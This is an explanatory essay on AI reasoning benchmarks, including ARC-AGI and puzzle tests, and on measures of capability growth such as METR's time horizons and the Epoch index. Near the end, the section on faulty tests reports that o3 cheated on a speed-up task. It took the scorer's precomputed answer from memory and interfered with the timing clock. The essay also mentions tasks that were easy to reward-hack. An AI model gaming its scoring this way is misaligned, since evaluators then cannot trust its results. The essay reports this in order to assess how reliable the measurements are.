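Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues built a more direct test of abduction in 2019. It gives a model two observations and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one case, a woman leaves her window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess. The model has to choose the more plausible explanation, such as a burglar climbing in. People chose correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best model. By 2021, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues had a model that scored 87.3%.

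This task gives the model the burglar hypothesis, so it tests how well the model chooses between hypotheses, which older programs could also do, and not whether it can come up with one. Bhagavatula and colleagues also asked models to write their own explanations. Human judges accepted 45% of the best model's explanations and 96% of those that people wrote. These results predate ChatGPT, so they provide very little evidence about current models.

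In 2023, Maksym Del and Mark Fishel tested AI models on a task closer to Larson's example of the detective Dupin. They collected 191 short mystery stories, each with a multiple-choice question about the solution. GPT-4 solved 38%, and earlier models did little better than chance. People solved 47% on average, so GPT-4 was already fairly close to an ordinary person, although the best human solvers got more than 80%.

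Of the newer tests, Batzoglou's from 2026 is the most directly relevant to the problem of inventing hypotheses, because the model has to think of the exceptions to the rules itself. But the test states its rules, which makes the task much better defined than explaining why a street is wet, where part of the difficulty is working out which rules matter.

### School problems with altered details

Another way to test understanding is to change a familiar question slightly. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, based on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had learned how to solve a problem should do equally well on every version of it.

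Many models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and some models scored 12 to 15 percentage points higher on their best set than on their worst. Chance alone could produce a gap this large, so it is not necessarily evidence of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the gap between the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points. The gap would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and always failed others.

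The strongest model of the time barely changed. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original problems and 94.9% on the altered ones.

Adding irrelevant information to the problems reduced accuracy much more, by between 17.5% and 65.7% depending on the model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

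Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that school problems rarely include useless facts, so a solver who has seen thousands of them will expect every number to matter. Children make this mistake too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers asked 97 young pupils the age of a ship's captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and 76 calculated an age from those numbers. Apple's study didn't test people, so it can't show that the models did worse than people would.

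François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, gives similar examples in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the usual trick question has one kilo of each. In another example, a girl called Alice has some brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters each brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice counts too, but models that got this right with common numbers often failed with unusual ones.

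Chollet thinks developers fix such failures one at a time. He writes that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, looking at wrong answers and supplying better ones. If he is right, a model that has been corrected on one question should fail again when the question is changed slightly. Anyone can easily test this on the day a model comes out by filling a template with new numbers. The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested came out before most developers had released reasoning models.

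### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, but both kinds failed completely on the longest. As the puzzles approached the length at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help much.

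Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. A player first moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen disks would take about 330,000. When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution, they could write one. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross under restrictions on who may be left with whom, had no solution.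 Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models as failing to solve impossible puzzles.

The token limit doesn't explain all of the Tower of Hanoi results. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models were already failing at that size. But a model can fail there even if it has learned the method. LeCun's formula implies that even a model that has learned it perfectly will usually make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves unless its error rate is tiny. Most people would probably make a mistake too, even with pen and paper.

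A less famous result in Apple's study is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, so the length of the solution can't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen far fewer examples of the river crossing in training.

In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles, and their results partly supported each side. Models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they worked through the solution in stages, so the output limit didn't fully explain their failures. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

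In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They made a separate request for each move and had several copies of the model vote on it. Errors over a long task are therefore not a fundamental barrier when each step is simple. However, the researchers supplied the method and divided up the work, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution itself.

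### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet thinks most tests of AI mistakenly measure skill at a task instead of intelligence. He argues that the two differ because a developer can produce skill with enough data or hand-written rules. Researchers learned little about human thought from IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, because a program that could only play chess was easier to build than a mind that could learn the game.

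He instead defines intelligence as how many new situations a system can handle per unit of information it has, whether that information is built in or learned from experience. For example, a neural network might need millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can do it in one or a few attempts because they understand the physics.

To measure a system's reasoning, a tester has to control what it knows beforehand and use tasks that its developers couldn't have prepared it for. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this purpose in 2018 and 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be that loose shapes fall to the bottom, or that only the largest shape remains. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task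 has its own rule, and none requires language or school knowledge.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Chollet estimates that developers scaled up language models by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and early 2025, but that the models' scores without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%.

Language models scored poorly on François Chollet's ARC-AGI test until December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet had been right that bigger models alone wouldn't solve the test. The gain came from letting the model work on each new problem during the test, which he calls test-time adaptation. But o3 was still a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, so its scores give little support to the view that current methods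 can't reach human-level reasoning.

### From 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet compared o3's performance to cracking a code with a supercomputer. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as its predecessor but requires longer chains of reasoning. Human testers averaged about five minutes per task.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, meaning that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. An individual could still fail many of the tasks.

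In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on this version of the test. In his textbook, written before the latest results, Chollet predicts that solving it will require something beyond the test-time methods available at the time. OpenAI reports a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

Results from much smaller systems show why the score alone is hard to interpret. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the same percentage as o3's cheaper run, though on a different set of tasks. It can only do grid puzzles, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

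*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the example grids, with some built-in knowledge about shapes. The program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. That is more than four times o3's score, although o3 was tested on a different set of tasks. But o3 could also write software and answer questions about history, so the program's higher score does not show that it has more general intelligence.

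François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that practice would help little, and it does help less than on most tests. But developers can generate as many puzzles in the same style as they want and train a model on them. The model still has to find a new rule for each puzzle, but training narrows the kinds of rules it has to consider.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), replaces still grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

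ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people could solve every game. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with a typical human player, so random exploration lowers the score. According to The Decoder, a model gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the human player, and later levels count for more because they require deeper understanding. A model therefore can't make up for a level it doesn't understand by finishing an easy one in fewer actions.

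In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue working from it. The table shows both sets of results, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

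| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

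Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that the site had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement between two models from the same company.

Whether the 99.9% score should count depends on what the harness contributes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that the result relied on heavy prompt optimisation and on OpenAI's own software, which rival developers can't use. The software objection is a good reason not to rank companies by this score. The prompt optimisation objection doesn't match ARC Prize's description, in which the adapter preserves reasoning and condenses the history. Neither feature gives the model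 information about the games, and human players also remember their recent reasoning.

When someone builds a harness for particular games, part of the intelligence behind the score may belong to the people who studied the games and wrote the harness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game its testers already knew, while it was scoring below 1% on the official test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% from July on the public demonstration games, also with a custom system.

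With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it could finish a game. In its notes, which were unusually precise, Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, positions and rules, and used it to plan sequences of moves. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to predict how the guards would move.

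This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's textbook, where he writes that deep learning has "basically no ability" to produce the exact, program-like abstractions that reasoning needs. He could answer that a model with notes, long reasoning and a code interpreter is no longer just deep learning, and that the combination is close to what he recommended. This answer would defend his theory of intelligence, but it would also mean that developers have found at least some of the missing parts.

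The games also involve abduction in a fairly plain sense. When a player presses a button and something unexpected happens, she has to guess a rule that would explain it, without a list of possible rules to choose from. Astra's success is therefore evidence against the claim that machines can't generate hypotheses. But this evidence comes from a very small world, where every cause is somewhere on the screen.

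### Chollet's view after Astra

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and real progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that it is AGI. Chollet reviewed that assessment before the foundation published it. According to Live Science, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch and suggested that people may look back and decide that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model.

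ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of "any skill", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Counting actions is also not enough to judge efficiency, because Chollet's ratio includes all the information a system has had, and Astra had learned from a vast amount of text before its first game.

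People also have prior experience, and there is no agreed way to compare it with an AI system's. Yann LeCun ran into this problem in November 2026, after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun wrote that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of data still don't have a car that can drive itself everywhere. A commenter replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. Counting those years at 16 waking hours a day gives the teenager about 100,000 hours of experience, but the companies still have at least 10,000 times as much.

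### What passing or failing can show

LeCun called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel had used almost the same words in February but drew a different conclusion. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and argue that there is no reason for abilities that occur together in people to do so in a machine.

A person who does well on an IQ test will probably be good at various other things, because researchers have found that these abilities are correlated in people. Language models can already score above the human average on such tests, but the correlation was measured only in people, so a model's score doesn't justify the same prediction. Similarly, if a stranger scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, it would be reasonable to expect her to cope well with a new job, but a model with that score would still have to be tested on the job's tasks.

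Failures are also easy to misread. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier will label it a gibbon. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and few would conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

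Tests can still be useful. A failure is better evidence of a model's limits if it persists after testers rule out other explanations. The impossible river crossings and the lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 were problems with the test conditions, and scores improved when somebody fixed them. The errors at eight disks remained even when the models could work in stages, so they are better evidence of those models' limits. Similarly, a pass is better evidence of flexible reasoning if the same system can do many unrelated things. A 76% score from a general-purpose model is therefore stronger evidence than the same score from a network that can only solve grid puzzles, though building that network took clever engineering.

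Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than machines at some things for as long as the two work differently. If they are right, superintelligence in the strict sense, meaning AI that exceeds people at virtually everything, may come much later than AI that is superhuman at most valuable work, or may never come. Their argument does little to counter the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a machine could do excellent research and still be unable to load a dishwasher. A better test of that forecast would be whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem when nobody has defined what counts as winning. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to measure this kind of open-ended innovation.

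## Measurements of how fast capability grows

Superintelligence forecasts depend more on how quickly models are improving than on what they can do today. Forecasters most often measure this improvement with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first gives software tasks to engineers and researchers with the relevant skills and records how long they take when they succeed. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of several files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor takes about eight hours.

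METR then runs a model on the same tasks, several times each, and a program scores each attempt. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time people needed for a task was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed at it. The best models of early 2025 completed nearly all the tasks that took people less than four minutes and very few of those that took more than four hours.

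The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. METR plots success against the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. The curve has a simple form when written as odds:

odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model has a 50% chance of success.

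For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% imply that *b* is about 0.58. The curve then gives the model an 85% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 72% chance for a one-hour task and a 33% chance for a 16-hour task, which is more than three times as long as its 50% horizon.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, starts with what it means for Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The hours are the time a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work unattended, as many people assume. A model might take 40 minutes to finish a task that would take a person 16 hours, and another model might run for three days on a task that would take a person ten minutes and still fail.

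The number also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His counterexample is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

METR's task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR uses generally skilled programmers, who may never have seen the code before. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR knew an expert in the particular field could often work much faster, perhaps ten times as fast. A task that METR lists as ten hours long might therefore take the person who normally does it only one hour.

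### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
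| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. Measured from 2019, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days, a rate that would multiply it by 3.6 in a year. Measured from 2023, it doubled every 131 days, which would multiply it by 7, and from 2024 it doubled every 89 days, which would multiply it by 17.

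The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. With METR's old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is growth by a factor of ten a year, compared with 17 under the new set. The models were the same, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

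The next readings were higher but less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote at the time. Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, about the longest horizon METR's tasks could measure.

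On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to figures from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

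That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures for the trends since 2024 and since 2023. This is very fast, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up during 2026. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks again, but the number doesn't support a forecast that AI would be visibly accelerating its own progress by now.

### What a doubling time does to a forecast

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours today and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year and reaches 16 × 2^3.33, or about 161 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. With an older estimate of the long-run doubling time, 207 days, the horizon doubles 1.76 times and reaches about 54 hours.

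The last column of this table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 278 hours | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 25 months |
| 131 days | 111 hours | 30 months |
| 207 days | 54 hours | 47 months |

Counting from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the series would reach a working year around spring 2028 with the 3.6-month doubling time and around spring 2030 with the 207-day one. Both rates come from periods within the same series. Which one to use depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last or is a temporary boost from developers' use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Developers can't keep scaling up this training as quickly once it takes a large share of their computing power.

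Ajeya Cotra faced this choice last January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, and gave only a 20% chance to more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is already at the top of her range, so the faster trend has been more accurate, at least for this year.

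An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 7 hours instead of METR's 16, the model is about 1.2 doublings behind METR's estimate, and every forecast date moves 4.3 months later at the faster rate.

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. They argue that a two-year project needs mostly the same skills as a one-year project, while a two-minute task may need skills that a one-minute task doesn't. If each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one, starting from 3.6 months, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 16 months instead of 20. The horizon would become infinite after three years, meaning that the model would have a better than even chance of succeeding at tasks of any length. The argument about skills is plausible, but METR has hardly any data on tasks long enough to test it.

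### Combining benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not rely on how long tasks take humans. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, it is meant to compare models over time, which is difficult because benchmarks keep being replaced. Nobody runs GPT-4 on the newest and hardest mathematics tests, and running Astra on a test that models mastered in 2024 would reveal little.

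Epoch's solution resembles the statistics behind some school exams. It gives each model a capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. It then predicts that the model's score will be

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. Models that took some of the same tests link those that took none in common.

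For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model at 160 should score 95% and 73%. The same 20-point rise in capability adds 22 percentage points to the easy score and 46 to the hard one. Saturation is the extreme case, in which even a large rise in capability adds almost nothing to the score.

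The index's scale is arbitrary, like Fahrenheit, so Epoch fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, and Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, which is close to that trend. Growth has therefore been fast and roughly steady since 2024 on both the index and the November time horizon.

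Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. This is very close to METR's own figure, but the two measures aren't independent, because both rely heavily on tasks in programming and other technical subjects.

Individual companies can differ from the overall trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's own version of the index, which Naam says rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Part of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

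### A measure without tasks

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, the average penalty that the first stage of training reduces. A lower figure means the model predicts text better. The measure requires no human testers, and models can't saturate it as they can a test with right answers.

OpenAI's published perplexity figures show much slower progress than the time horizon does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure in nearly three years. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from about four minutes to about six hours. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from reasoning models.

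If that is right, critics who said that progress in predicting text was slowing had a point, but their conclusion about AI progress was still wrong. Log-perplexity has improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, though Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. The figures are also hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently. Log-perplexity also leaves out much of what forecasters care about, since it had stayed nearly flat while models learned to do hours of programming.

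### Whether equal steps are equal

On a logarithmic graph of time horizons, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps are equally hard, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He estimated from the data how difficulty varies with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

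Nearly all of the well-known acceleration of 2024 took place across the flat stretch, where a small improvement in a model lengthens its horizon a lot. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about five minutes, and o1 had reached about 40 minutes by December, a doubling every two to three months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both beyond that stretch, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months. METR's 89-day figure therefore looks too fast as a guide to the future, but the flat stretch doesn't undermine the November figure of 3.6 months.

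*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this worry to every measure of AI capability, because none has a fixed unit. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Someone who says that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" may therefore be describing the scale instead of the AI.

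This is a good argument against treating a straight line on one of these graphs as a law of nature, but it is weaker against predictions about which tasks models will be able to do. If models complete month-long programming projects in 2028, that will matter to software companies whether the step from a week to a month was a large or small gain in capability.

### Errors in the human times

METR's critics have often focused on the people it timed. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

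*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times could matter. METR had averaged the times of successful attempts and treated the result as exact. That ignores people who gave up or failed, who would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

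The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 could do 12 hours of work, but a weak reason to doubt that models are improving quickly.

METR would have underestimated the growth rate if it gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so recent models' horizons would understate their ability. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the public data.

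The longest tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. In January, 31 of METR's tasks were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 lengths were estimates. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks over eight hours and noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. With so few tasks left that a model can't do, the data barely limit how far right the fitted curve can go, which is why the interval could extend to 66 hours.

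Timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive. To measure a horizon of 161 hours properly, METR would need tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some that take a skilled engineer two or three months. It would have to pay several engineers to do each task, and some of them would fail. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models might already have longer horizons by the time the engineers finished.

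### Success half the time

Marcus also complains that a 50% success rate is a low standard. A company would not keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would take about seven months to reach that earlier 50% horizon.

Time horizons look much shorter at higher standards of reliability. If the curve for Opus 4.5 holds at high success rates, the model's 95% horizon was less than two minutes, and its 99% horizon was about seven seconds. These estimates are unreliable because a few faulty tasks can ruin the fit at that end of the curve. A model can never score 99% on a set in which 3% of the tasks are impossible, for example. For the same reason, METR's data can't show how close models are to the reliability that many jobs require.

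How much reliability matters depends on how hard the work is to check. A 50% success rate can be enough for a program with good tests, but for legal advice or a change to a hospital's records, finding an error may take as long as doing the work. AI research contains both kinds of task, so the 50% horizon overstates how much of that research a model could take over, and the 99% horizon would understate it.

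### Faulty tests and cheating

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

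The two faults have opposite effects. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that could reject a correct solution, so a perfect programmer might score only around 84%. A model that has memorised a published fix can pass without solving the problem, and may even have memorised the odd detail that a faulty test requires. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect better programming or more memorisation, and OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. In 2026 it also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

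METR's tasks have had similar problems. METR removed or revised 68 of the original 170 tasks between its first set and the January version. Some revisions only corrected the figure for how long a task takes a human, but METR says most of the changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could get the points without doing the work.

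In 2025, METR caught o3 cheating on a task that asked it to speed up a program. The model searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the clock timing it. Testers can count such a run as a failure only if they notice the cheating, and they may never learn whether the model could have done the task honestly. As models get better at programming, they also get better at finding weaknesses in scoring programs, so undetected cheating could make progress look faster than it is.

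### Work that a computer cannot check

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for the forecasters than the measurement errors described so far. Nearly every task has an answer that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works most readily on such tasks, so these benchmarks measure progress where current methods are strongest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures but warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems without outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because developers haven't trained models for that setup, though Epoch also had too little early data to be sure of detecting an acceleration.

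Witkin quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real work. A computer scores all of them automatically, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited budget, and few punish a single mistake severely. Someone running a research project faces all of these demands. In the October figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a time horizon of a working week would suggest.

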